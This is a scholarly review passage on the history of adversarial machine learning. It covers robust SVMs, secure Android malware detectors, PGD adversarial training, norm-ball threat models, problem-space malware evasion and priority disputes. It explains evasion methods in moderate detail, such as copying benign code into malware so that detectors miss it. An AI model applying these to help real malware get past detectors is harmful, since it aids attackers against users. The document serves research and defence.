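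If he had a budget of 0.2 for each of 1,000 examples and all of them had margins below 1, the total loss would rise by 600 instead of 0.6. Earlier researchers had trained robust classifiers with a separate budget for each example. Xu and colleagues considered this overly conservative because it prepares for the worst disturbance of every example at once. They cited evidence that an ordinary regularised SVM often does better when the disturbance is neutral noise.

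But a separate budget is the right assumption for an evasion attack, because a spammer can alter every message he sends. Later work on deep networks adopted this assumption. So although the theorem explains why regularisation makes a classifier somewhat more robust, it doesn't show that a regularised SVM can withstand an attacker at test time.

The kernel version is an even weaker security guarantee. The disturbances apply to the transformed examples. A classifier with an RBF kernel can always separate these perfectly, so the penalty c‖w‖ is only an upper limit on the damage to the training set. This result does not conflict with the attack in which Šrndić and Laskov moved all 100 malicious PDF files across an RBF SVM's boundary, because each file had its own budget.

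Xu and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why SVMs work well on new data, though they also mention spammers and cite Globerson and Roweis. They treated a test set as a slightly disturbed copy of the training set, so robustness to small disturbances implies good performance on both. They also note that Bertsimas and Fertis found the linear result independently in 2008.

### Even weights in an Android malware detector

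Security researchers had an intuitive reason to limit the largest weight. If a filter spreads its weight evenly over many features, an attacker has to change more of them. Kolcz and Teo worked on this idea in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (2009), written for a conference on email and spam. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) describes Kolcz and Teo's approach as heuristic. One technique of this kind trains many linear classifiers on random subsets of the examples and features and averages their weights.

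Demontis and colleagues wanted a method with a firmer basis, and they tried it on Drebin, a detector for Android malware. Drebin is a linear SVM that records whether an app contains particular strings, such as a request for permission to send text messages or the address of a website. All the features are either present or absent, so changing K of them lowers the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. Per change, this is never more than the largest weight. Demontis and colleagues therefore trained the usual SVM with one added constraint:

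lower bound ≤ wₖ ≤ upper bound, for every feature k

They chose the bounds by simulating attacks on held-out apps and balancing accuracy under attack against accuracy on unaltered apps. They used data from about 121,000 harmless and 5,600 malicious apps and kept the 10,000 most informative features.

The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, 1 in the averaged classifier and 0.5 in the secure SVM. When the attacker knew the model, changing two features cut the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, while the secure SVM's rate fell that far only after fifteen changes. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, though the ratio of fifteen to two is closer to seven or eight. At the same false-alarm rate, the secure SVM detected only slightly less unaltered malware.

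The constraint also changed what the attacker had to do. He mostly added features that are rare in malware when attacking the ordinary SVM, which is fairly easy because he can, for instance, insert a web address in code that never runs. Against the secure SVM, he mostly removed features that are common in malware, which is harder to do without breaking the app.

Demontis and colleagues connect their method with the theorem of Xu and colleagues. An attacker who makes a few large changes has an ℓ1 limit, so the matching penalty is on the largest weight, which the method's bounds keep small. The theorem supports this choice of penalty, but its shared budget doesn't describe an attacker who can alter every app, so the evidence that the secure SVM resists attack comes from the experiments. *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (2016), by several of the same researchers, had already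 recommended choosing the regulariser to suit the expected attack and penalising the two kinds of error differently.

If a detector's features are too easy to copy, an attacker can make enough changes to a malicious app that its features become almost identical to those of harmless apps. No classifier using those features can then tell them apart, whatever its weights. Encrypting the malicious code can also hide it from Drebin, which never runs the apps it examines. Demontis and colleagues accept these limits and say the secure SVM's performance against well-informed attackers may be unsatisfying.

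Spreading weight evenly across features also does not help against small changes to every feature. The penalty in that case is ε‖w‖₁, which is the same for ten weights of 0.1 as for a single weight of 1.

### Adversarial training of deep networks

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the ℓ∞ penalty for logistic regression, which uses a smooth relative of the hinge loss. The worst-case loss becomes

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

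The printed formula also multiplies the penalty by y, which must be a mistake because it would reward large weights for one of the two classes.

They pointed out that the penalty sits inside the loss, where its effect can disappear. If the attack reduces an example's margin from 5 to 4.4, the example still contributes almost nothing to the worst-case loss. Ordinary regularisation penalises large weights however good the margins are. In Xu and colleagues' theorem, the penalty stays outside the loss because their adversary has one perturbation limit shared across all examples and can always use it on a misclassified one.

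The difference was large in practice. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied an ordinary ℓ1 penalty to the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network with an error above 5% on its training digits. Smaller coefficients let it learn but brought no benefit. Adversarial training worked well with an ε of 0.25, a hundred times as large.

The training gave equal weight to the loss on each original digit and the loss on a version altered by the fast gradient sign method, and it recomputed the altered versions as the network changed. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. The error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an attacked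 digit, however, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

At this point adversarial training seemed not to reduce accuracy. But Goodfellow and colleagues measured its benefit with the same one-step attack they had used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a large ε had no real resistance to many-step attacks. The one-step attack produces such a narrow range of altered images that a network can learn to handle only those. Mądry and colleagues also criticised a 2015 study by Shaham and colleagues, which reported 70% accuracy against one-step changes of up to 0.7 per pixel, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

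Mądry and colleagues trained against a stronger attacker:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the training image.
2. Change every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any pixel that has gone beyond ε back to the limit, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
4. Update the network's weights to lower its loss on the resulting image.

The first three steps are projected gradient descent, or PGD. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack on PDF detectors used the same loop of gradient steps and projections, but lowered the classifier's score instead of raising its loss.

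The digit network trained against 40-step attacks with an ε of 0.3, and the CIFAR-10 network trained against 7-step attacks with an ε of 8 grey levels out of 255. The table shows their accuracy at these values of ε.

| Test images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One-step attack | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest direct attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest attack made on an independently trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

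With ordinary training, the digit network read only 6.4% of digits correctly under the one-step attack, so training against the worst case brought a large improvement. But on CIFAR-10, the network trained this way mislabelled more than half of the attacked pictures, and Mądry and colleagues called its robustness "still far from satisfactory".

The results also depend on the limit used in training. The digit network's accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could slightly exceed that limit of 0.3. The network kept much of its accuracy against changes measured by the ℓ2 norm, but this test also used PGD, so a different attack might have found more errors.

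### What did not carry over from linear models

The worst change to a linear classifier's input follows from the signs of its weights. Nobody has a comparable formula for a deep network, so training has to search for a damaging change to every image. With seven attack steps, each update takes roughly eight gradient computations instead of one. The search may also miss the worst change, and then the network trains against a weaker one.

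Mądry and colleagues examined this risk by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at changes to the image that were far apart but produced very similar losses. This suggests that one run of PGD does nearly as well as many, and Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They acknowledged that rare changes with much higher losses might still exist. A low worst-case loss would guarantee safety if it could be computed exactly, as it can for a linear model, but PGD gives only a lower bound on it.

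The theory of the outer problem had a similar gap. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights on the worst-case images, but it assumes a smooth loss and an exact solution to the attacker's problem. Deep networks satisfy neither condition, yet the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

The link with regularisation survives only as an approximation. If the loss is nearly linear around an image, the worst ℓ∞ change raises it to about

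L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

so adversarial training resembles the penalty on large gradients that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested. Larger changes can take the image to places where the gradient is quite different. Suppose a loss is x² and the input is 0.1. For an ε of 0.3, the formula predicts a worst-case loss of 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.07, but moving x to 0.4 gives 0.16. This is probably also why training on one-step attacks can work for small ε and fail for large ε.

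Robust training also required larger networks. Mądry and colleagues started with a small digit network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second. It learned to read digits with ordinary training, but when they trained it against PGD, it gave every digit the same label. The worst-case loss fell as they repeatedly doubled the network's size. A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of permitted changes around each training image, not only the images themselves, and that can require a much more complicated boundary.

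Goodfellow and colleagues had concluded from a similar argument that linear models lack the capacity to resist attacks, and that only models with a hidden layer are worth training to resist them. That conclusion may hold for faint changes to every pixel of an image, but it is too strong as a general rule. The secure SVM shows that a linear detector can become considerably harder to evade when the attacker can change only a few features.

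Accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell more. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' wide network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. For digits, the loss was only 0.4 percentage points. Ilyas and colleagues' account of fragile but useful patterns offers one possible explanation, since a network that doesn't use such patterns loses information that would have helped it on ordinary pictures. Xu and colleagues' objection to separate budgets also applies here, because the network is trained as if every picture will be attacked, which reduces its accuracy on unaltered ones.

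Mądry and colleagues don't cite Globerson and Roweis, Kolcz and Teo, or Xu and colleagues. They do cite Wald and a 2009 textbook on robust optimisation by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski. Globerson and Roweis had compared their method with an earlier one by El Ghaoui and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues also drew on the work of El Ghaoui and of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski. Mądry and colleagues therefore seem to have taken the min-max formula from the same branch of mathematics as the SVM researchers, rather than from the SVM work itself. The two lines of work weren't completely separate, because Mądry and colleagues cite a 2016 thesis by Torkamani on robust large-margin methods, the family that includes SVMs. They also credit two deep-learning papers from 2015 with earlier versions of the min-max problem. Goodfellow and colleagues' penalty for logistic regression is more likely to be a rediscovery,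 since they derived it from their own attack and cite none of the earlier work on robust SVMs.

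## From the attacker's costs to a fixed perturbation size

The min-max formula behind adversarial training works for any set S of permitted changes, so a defender has to choose one before training. In research on spam and malware, S depended on the attacker's interests. For a spammer, S contained every edit that still let the message sell the product and cost him less than the sale would bring in. Most image researchers instead chose a norm ball, which permits any change that keeps the input within a fixed distance ε of the original, so they no longer had to ask whether anyone would want to make such a change.

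Typical versions of the two threat models compare as follows.

| | Attacker's costs | Norm ball |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get spam or malware accepted as harmless | Cause any wrong label, or a chosen one |
| Starting input | The attacker's own message or file, which he can replace | A test image that he didn't choose |
| Permitted changes | Any that he can make and afford | Any of size ε or less |
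| What he must preserve | The sales pitch or the working malware | Closeness to the original pixel values |
| Measure of success | Profit, or the lowest cost of evasion | Share of test images that the model gets wrong |

The two models can lead to similar formulas. Lowd and Meek's cost function, for example, is a weighted distance from the spammer's ideal message. But its weights represent lost sales, so a different product would need different weights, whereas the same ε applies to every picture regardless of what it shows.

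Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand networks, and tiny changes suited that purpose. If two pictures look identical to a person but a network labels them differently, at least one label must be wrong. Later researchers kept the tiny changes but often presented their defences as a contribution to security. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected to this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They counted well over fifty defence papers that used nearly the same norm-ball rules and knew of none that had tried to secure a real system. They exempted the older work on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism.

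### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by what they are free to submit.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
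| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that has to get past a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirate who streams the boxing match has to get past a program that compares his video with the copyrighted one. His viewers want to see the fight and will put up with cropped edges or a recording filmed off a television screen, so he has no reason to hide his changes from them. In the face-recognition example, guards may be watching, but they never see the attacker without his disguise. The disguise therefore has to look like a real face, but it doesn't have to resemble his own.

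It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them, as owners of spam filters do. In most norm-ball papers, the defender must move first and withstand every attack invented later, which is much harder.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need to make an undetectable change, and found no convincing example. They accepted that a subtle change can be useful, because the attacker can deny it more easily or use it for longer. But if the subtle version fails, he can try a more obvious one, so a defence that stops only subtle changes doesn't stop him.

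### Stop signs, number plates and cheques

The most popular example in the defence papers was a stop sign altered so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle. Cars need to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also knocks them down. In the best-known demonstration with real signs, the changes were plainly visible.

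Their other cases went much the same way:

- **Number plates.** A driver might want a plate that people read correctly and traffic cameras misread. But people can review the photographs, and anyone who gets the fine by mistake can contest it. Mud on the plate defeats both the software and the reviewer.
- **Cheques.** Papernot and colleagues had suggested a cheque that a network reads as a larger amount. A bank teller who compares the image with the transaction would notice the difference and reverse it, so the criminal may prefer an ordinary forgery that also fools the teller.
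- **Faces.** Other researchers had made glasses that cause a face-recognition system to take the wearer for someone else. At a guarded checkpoint, a good prosthetic mask would be better, since the guard can look at the picture the system has matched.
- **Malware.** A malware author has no reason to start from a random file in the defender's collection and change only a few features. He can rewrite or encrypt the code.

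The stop sign is a less clear-cut case than Gilmer and colleagues suggested. Somebody will soon notice a sign lying on the ground, whereas a few odd stickers might stay up for months. This gives an attacker a reason to make the change look innocent, but stickers can look innocent without being invisible. Two years later, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still described it as unclear how the usual threat model applies to deployed vision systems.

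### Errors outside the ball

A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Suppose a picture shows a one-pixel-wide white line on a black background. Moving the line sideways by one pixel changes some pixels from 0 to 1, the largest ℓ∞ change possible, yet hardly anyone would notice. Raising the whole background from 0 to 0.3 is much more noticeable, but it is within the limit that Mądry and colleagues used for digits.

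Gilmer and colleagues tested that digit network, which was then the best defence under the ℓ∞ rules, against an attacker who only had to keep the digit readable. They kept every pixel within two steps of a bright one unchanged and let the attacker change the rest freely, which reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. They also tried drawing a straight line at a random angle across each digit, which required no knowledge of the network. The median number of attempts before an error was six.

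The network unsurprisingly failed, because nobody had trained it to resist such changes. But the test also showed that a larger ε can't solve the problem. A norm ball big enough to include these altered digits would also include readable images of other digits, so the correct label would vary within the ball.

An attacker may not have to alter the input at all. He can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues called the test set attack. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photo shows a hot dog, had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Adversarial training often makes this attack easier. On CIFAR-10, it raised the error of Mądry and colleagues' network on unaltered pictures from 4.8% to 12.7%, so the attacker would need about 8 attempts on average instead of 21.

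Goodfellow co-wrote the paper but disagreed with his co-authors about this. He argued that the total amount of input space on which a model errs matters less than how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. The fast gradient sign method produces one point per image, and together these points have no volume. Yet on an undefended network, nearly all of them are errors that anyone with the gradient can find.

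Goodfellow proposed choosing a model according to how often attacks are expected. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by 7.9 percentage points, and the resulting network classifies 45.8% of attacked pictures correctly. If an ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong, adversarial training gives higher overall accuracy once attackers supply more than about 15% of the pictures. In the paper's own example, which used a different defence, the threshold was 7.1%. A spam filter may well get that share of its input from attackers, but a program that sorts holiday photos probably won't.

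Gilmer and colleagues recommended that security work start from an attack people actually use. They praised a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley that could handle deliberate misspellings, which were common in spam at the time. They also suggested training on some kinds of alteration and testing on others, and looking for protection outside the classifier, such as having a voice assistant alert its owner whenever it receives a command.

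### The case for the norm ball

The same paper gives the main arguments for norm balls, the first of which is that they allow a precise test. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant small perturbations to be a toy problem, easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. A picture very close to one with a known label should have the same label, so a program can generate and label any number of new test cases without asking a person. No comparable program can decide whether a change preserves the content of a picture. Some of the best measures of image similarity are themselves deep networks, the kind of model being tested.

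A network that fails the test inside a very small ball can't be called robust in the wider sense either. An undetectable change necessarily preserves the content of a picture, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge, so an attacker with more freedom can make that change too. This argument assumes that the attacker can set each pixel exactly, which someone who puts stickers on a road sign cannot do. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, as the lines drawn across digits showed.

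The third argument, which Goodfellow made, is that studying small perturbations is useful basic research into the shortcomings of deep networks, whatever its value for security. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is a good example, since it worked only because the altered dogs still looked like dogs. Gilmer and colleagues did not object to such research, but they wanted defence papers either to describe a realistic attacker or to drop the claim about security.

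A fixed norm and budget also made guarantees possible. For a linear classifier with ‖w‖₁ = 3, an input with a margin of 1.5 keeps its label as long as every feature changes by less than 0.5. Similarly, if the correct class's lead over its nearest rival in a deep network shrinks by at most K per unit of change to the input, a lead of m guarantees the label for every change smaller than m/K. But a small enough K is hard to find. The limits that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet's layers multiply to almost 800,000, which would make the guarantee useless.

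Other researchers have found much better certification methods, but Biggio said in a 2025 lecture updating his survey with Roli that certification is feasible only in simple cases. In other cases, researchers count how often attacks fail. The failure rate is an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might succeed, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound.

Shared rules also made results comparable. Athalye and colleagues could check nine defences against their designers' claims because those claims stated a limit on the attacker. A vaguer promise to stop realistic attacks would have been harder to refute. Measuring robustness was still difficult. Computing the worst change within a norm ball is NP-hard in general, and Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that had already turned out to be weaker than reported. The best defences trained directly against the chosen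 limit, and their robustness seemed not to extend to other threat models, despite hopes that a solution would carry over to other problems.

### Android apps that still have to run

The norm ball leaves out the difficulty of producing the altered object. An image attacker who has calculated new pixel values has his picture. A malware author who has calculated a new list of features still needs an app that yields this list, and no formula turns the list back into an app. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains the lists, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. They set four conditions for an attack on a real object:

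1. The attacker has the means to make the changes automatically. He may, for example, be able to add code but not remove it.
2. The object still does what it did before, as far as a set of tests can show.
3. The object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
4. The changes survive ordinary processing, such as a program that deletes unused code.

An earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues had trouble meeting the fourth condition because it added permissions that the app never used. A simple check could find and remove them.

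Meeting these conditions usually changes features that the attacker would have preferred to leave alone. Suppose he wants to add a feature with a weight of −0.5, but the code that contains it also brings in features with weights of +0.2 and +0.1. The malware score then falls by only 0.2. Pierazzi and colleagues write the final list of features as

x + δ + η

where x is the original list, δ is the change the attacker wanted, and η contains the side effects. He can rarely calculate η in advance, so he has to search among real modifications for one that works.

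"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" proves that an attack in the problem space can exist only if one exists in the feature space under the constraints that apply there. A defender who could rule out feature-space attacks would therefore rule out problem-space attacks too. The converse holds if the attacker can set each feature to any permitted value without changing the others. This is true of pixels but seldom of software, which is why image researchers could treat the two spaces as one.

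Pierazzi and colleagues then attacked both Drebin, the linear Android detector, and the secure SVM that Demontis and colleagues had designed to replace it. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly 10% of them malicious, and trained both detectors on two-thirds of the apps. The attacker, who knew each detector completely, copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones and arranged for the copied code never to run. Each piece could add at most one permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous. The researchers ran the modified apps on an emulator to check that they still worked.

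| Detector | Malicious test apps detected before the attack (of 5,952) | Modified apps built without software errors | Share of these that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 5,330 | 85% to 89.5% | 100% |
| Secure SVM | 4,108 | 73.3% to 80.4% | 100% |

The lower figure in each range is for an attacker who wanted the modified apps to be far past the decision boundary. The errors came from bugs in a code analysis tool, and Pierazzi and colleagues excluded the affected apps from their success rate. If those apps count as failures, the attack worked on roughly 73% to 90% of the apps. Most modifications took less than 100 seconds, and none took longer than about 33 minutes.

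The secure SVM forced the attacker to change more features, as intended. But this hardly made the attack harder, because a single piece of copied code can add many features at once. Whichever detector the attacker targeted, the size and other statistics of the modified apps mostly stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. Counting changed features had therefore overestimated the protection. Security researchers had chosen this measure, so they, like image researchers, had mistaken a convenient distance for the attacker's effort.

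One possible defence is a classifier whose malware score can only rise when an app gains features, so adding code would not help malware evade detection. Incer and colleagues had built such a classifier for Windows malware, but it raised many false alarms and reduced the detection rate by 13% on average. Research on attacks that leave an Android app working has continued, for example in *DroidBreaker* (2026).

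### What real attackers do

An attack can be feasible but not worth the effort. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do and found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, that involved adversarial examples or gradients. This is weak evidence on its own, since a spammer has no reason to report how he got past a filter.

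Their second, more direct source was data from a security company's working deep-learning detector for phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small number of the others and found tricks that had been around for decades.

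However, these pages can't show how common gradient attacks are, because they all came from the region where the detector was unsure. A successful maximum-confidence attack would have produced a page that the detector confidently accepted, so the experts would never have seen it. The paper's title goes further than its evidence. In the paper's slides, the answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

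The study also describes how Facebook detects spam. A message has to pass several layers of checks, which combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning works best in the last layer, which few messages reach. Attackers also don't learn the result immediately, so an attack that needs thousands of quick answers to trace a decision boundary would fail.

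In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an optimisation method. A count of queries leaves out the hours of skilled work, which may well be the larger burden on the attacker.

Researchers rarely measure such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They classed 88 as adversarial machine learning, and 78 of these dealt only with deep learning. Three gave a cost in dollars, but only for expenses, and none counted human labour. Dalvi and colleagues had assigned a cost to every edit in 2004, though they made up the figures. By this measure, even the security conferences had largely abandoned the economic question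 the field began with.

Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines published "real-world" attacks, mostly from a public list of case studies. Some wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wants. Academics had carried out others without malice, so it was unclear who else would attempt them. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks claimed to achieve over 95% success in fewer than 1,000 queries did worse in tests on commercial image services.

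*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors a powerful research tool with little practical use, because an intruder can't see the model's gradients and outsiders aren't meant to query the model. The paper bases this partly on work by Apruzzese and colleagues, so its support isn't fully independent. But an attacker can compute gradients on a surrogate model, as Šrndić and Laskov did against PDFrate. The evidence does suggest that most attackers have had easier options.

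### Clear problems and realistic ones

At the end of his October 2025 lecture, Biggio described two decades of work on attacks against classifiers as toy problems with a clear mathematical formulation, yet he thought progress had been small because reliable evaluation is difficult. He expected that securing the model alone could still help where the inputs have few dimensions and the attacker faces real constraints. One of his examples was a firewall that blocks attempts to smuggle database commands into a website, where robust training raised robustness to disguised commands from 40% to more than 90%.

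Biggio contrasted this work with the security of large language models. He considered attacks on these models more realistic but said that security is ill-defined, because researchers have no clear definition of alignment, which roughly means behaving as people intend. With a norm ball, it is at least clear what counts as a successful attack. He concluded that without a clear definition of alignment, the security of language models is clearly harder to evaluate.

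## The claim that deep learning rediscovered known results

One of Biggio's first slides in the same lecture has the heading "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!", which refers to the year Szegedy and colleagues presented their paper at a conference. He and Roli had already made this complaint in their 2017 survey, which *Pattern Recognition* published in 2018. They call the 2014 start date the primary misconception about the field and write that researchers on deep networks had been "re-discovering well-known phenomena" that others had largely explored before them.

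### When the field began

They are plainly right about the date. Dalvi and colleagues published in 2004, and in 2006 Barreno, Nelson and colleagues published "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?", which sorted attacks by, among other things, whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only with the inputs to a finished model. In 2010 the journal *Machine Learning* devoted a special issue to learning in adversarial environments. Even 2004 is a somewhat arbitrary start, since Biggio and Roli mention that Matsumoto and colleagues had fooled fingerprint scanners before then with fake fingers made of a plastic-like material.

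It is less clear who held the misconception. Biggio and Roli list eleven papers that they say implicitly accept the 2014 date. One of them, the defensive distillation paper by Papernot and colleagues, cites the 2013 evasion paper. A paper can cite older work and still treat the subject as new, so this doesn't refute the complaint, but it does mean the complaint covers people who knew some of the older work. Biggio himself treats 2014 as a turning point in his lecture, where he calls the decade up to 2014 "Before A.E." (adversarial examples) and the next one "After A.E."

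Both the survey and the lecture include a timeline that shows the older work alongside the work on deep networks. It lists papers by the date of their peer-reviewed publication, which for deep-learning papers was usually some months after they first appeared online.

| Work | First public | Date in the 2025 timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, evasion attacks | September 2013 | 2013 |
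| Szegedy and colleagues | 21 December 2013 | 2014 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | December 2014 | 2015 |
| Carlini and Wagner's longer paper | August 2016 | 2017 |
| Mądry and colleagues | June 2017 | 2018 |

This convention is common, but it makes a three-month gap between the first two papers look like a year. Biggio also took part in the history his timeline covers, and co-wrote work included in four of its eight entries for the older field.

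### Gradient attacks

By December 2013, security researchers had known for years that linear classifiers were easy to evade, but gradient attacks on nonlinear classifiers were much newer. Biggio and colleagues wrote that earlier work on evasion had been limited to linear classifiers and "convex-inducing" ones, where one of the two classes occupies a region without dents or holes. Their own attack had been public for three months when Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs, so the evasion of nonlinear classifiers by gradient attacks was hardly well known.

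Biggio and Roli call the two results a "parallel discovery" that "started from different premises". They report, without quoting him, that Goodfellow, who co-wrote the image paper, explained this in one of his talks. They also thank him for feedback on their timeline, so he had seen it, but he may not have agreed with all of it. Biggio is less consistent in the 2025 lecture. He writes on one slide that deep-learning researchers "independently re-discovered" adversarial examples, on the next that they made an "independent discovery", and on a later one simply "The Discovery of Adversarial Examples".

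The references in the image paper support the account that the two groups started from different premises. Szegedy and colleagues cite work on visualising what networks respond to, deep learning in general, object detection and word representations. They also cite a 2010 paper by Baehrens and colleagues on explaining a classifier's individual decisions. Biggio and colleagues had taken their attack from Golland, who also wanted to explain a classifier rather than fool it. Both groups drew on research into interpreting models, which makes it less surprising that they arrived at similar attacks in the same year.

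Biggio and Roli's survey has 125 references but does not cite Golland. Their account of how they came to the attack mentions Šrndić and Laskov's claim about the RBF detector, but not Golland's technique, which Biggio, Roli and their co-authors had credited in 2013. The omission was presumably an oversight, but it shows how easily a precursor can be left out of a field's history, even by people who once credited it.

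### Surrogates

Biggio and Roli cite the substitute attack that Papernot and colleagues published in 2016 as an example of independent rediscovery, since researchers had already used surrogate classifiers in 2013.

But the later work doesn't look independent. Papernot and several of his co-authors had cited the 2013 paper a year earlier, when they proposed defensive distillation. They also knew about the surrogate-based attack on PDFrate, because they criticise it in an appendix. They more likely took a known idea and added a new way of generating the training data, though they may still have given their predecessors too little credit.

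The idea of building a surrogate wasn't entirely new in 2013 either. In 2005, Lowd and Meek's attacker had worked out a filter's weights from its outputs, which amounts to copying it. Biggio and colleagues acknowledged this by suggesting that an attacker could use Lowd and Meek's methods to collect better data for a surrogate.

### Projected gradient steps

Biggio and Roli's other explicit example is iterative attacks with projected gradients. They write that Mądry and colleagues independently rediscovered these attacks, and they list three uses as earlier. Two of them, on PDF malware in 2013 and 2014, did come first. The third, their own group's attack on a robot's vision system, dates from 2017, the same year as Mądry and colleagues' work, so it can't establish priority.

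Mądry and colleagues call the method "the standard method for large-scale constrained optimization" rather than presenting it as a discovery, and they credit an earlier paper with using it against networks. Their citation number points to an article by Huang and colleagues, but the reference numbers in this part of the text seem to be off by one, so they probably meant the next entry, a 2016 paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. Biggio's 2025 timeline also lists Kurakin and colleagues as the source of the iterative attack on deep networks.

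So both groups applied the same textbook method to the same kind of problem, and the security researchers did so about three years earlier. But the PDF papers contain nothing comparable to Mądry and colleagues' tests with random starting points, or to the networks they trained against the attack.

### Attacks at high confidence

The 2013 paper recommended attacks that make the classifier err with high confidence, which a small shift of the threshold can't stop. Biggio and Roli write that Carlini and Wagner "exploited a similar idea" to break several later defences. In the 2025 timeline, Biggio goes further and attributes Carlini and Wagner's success against distillation to their use of maximum-confidence attacks rather than minimum-distance ones.

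This doesn't accurately describe Carlini and Wagner's main result. The attack that broke distillation minimized the change to the image and gained nothing from extra confidence once the model chose the wrong label. They did use high-confidence images in a separate transfer experiment. That experiment resembles the older argument, although its purpose was to make the images transfer to another model, not to survive a change of threshold.

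### Defences

Biggio and Roli also find precedents for defences. They describe Dalvi and colleagues' filter as retraining repeatedly on simulated attacks, which they consider "not very different" from adversarial training. The description is loose, because the filter instead used the spammer's best plan to recalculate the probability of each message. Lowd and Meek's retraining on disguised spam is a closer match to adversarial training.

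Adversarial training in deep learning also has a documented early history, which begins outside the research on evading classical models. In their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues trained a small digit network on ordinary images and a pool of adversarial examples that they kept refreshing with new ones. Its error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6% with only a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They compared their method to hard-negative mining, an object-detection technique that finds the examples a model gets wrong and gives them more weight in the next round of training. Their aim was better accuracy on ordinary digits, and they reported no test of whether the network had become harder to fool.

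The survey also gives randomisation as a precedent. Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed in 2008 that a classifier should give slightly random answers, so that an attacker who sends test inputs learns less about it. Deep-learning researchers later tried related defences, such as randomly resizing and padding images, but the 2008 proposal was meant to hide information from an attacker who could only query the system. Biggio and Roli acknowledge that it was still an open question whether random answers make a surrogate model much harder to train. So even a deep-learning researcher who knew the older work could not have learned from it whether such defences work.

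### What the reference lists show

Goodfellow and colleagues' summary of earlier results lists the vulnerability of shallow softmax models as one of the findings of Szegedy and colleagues. Dalvi and colleagues had evaded another linear classifier nine years before the Szegedy paper. Goodfellow and colleagues also describe adversarial training as "learning to play an adversarial game" without mentioning the games that security researchers had written about. Someone who knew the spam papers would probably have cited them at one of these points, so the omissions are better evidence that Goodfellow and colleagues didn't know the papers than a gap in the reference list alone would be.

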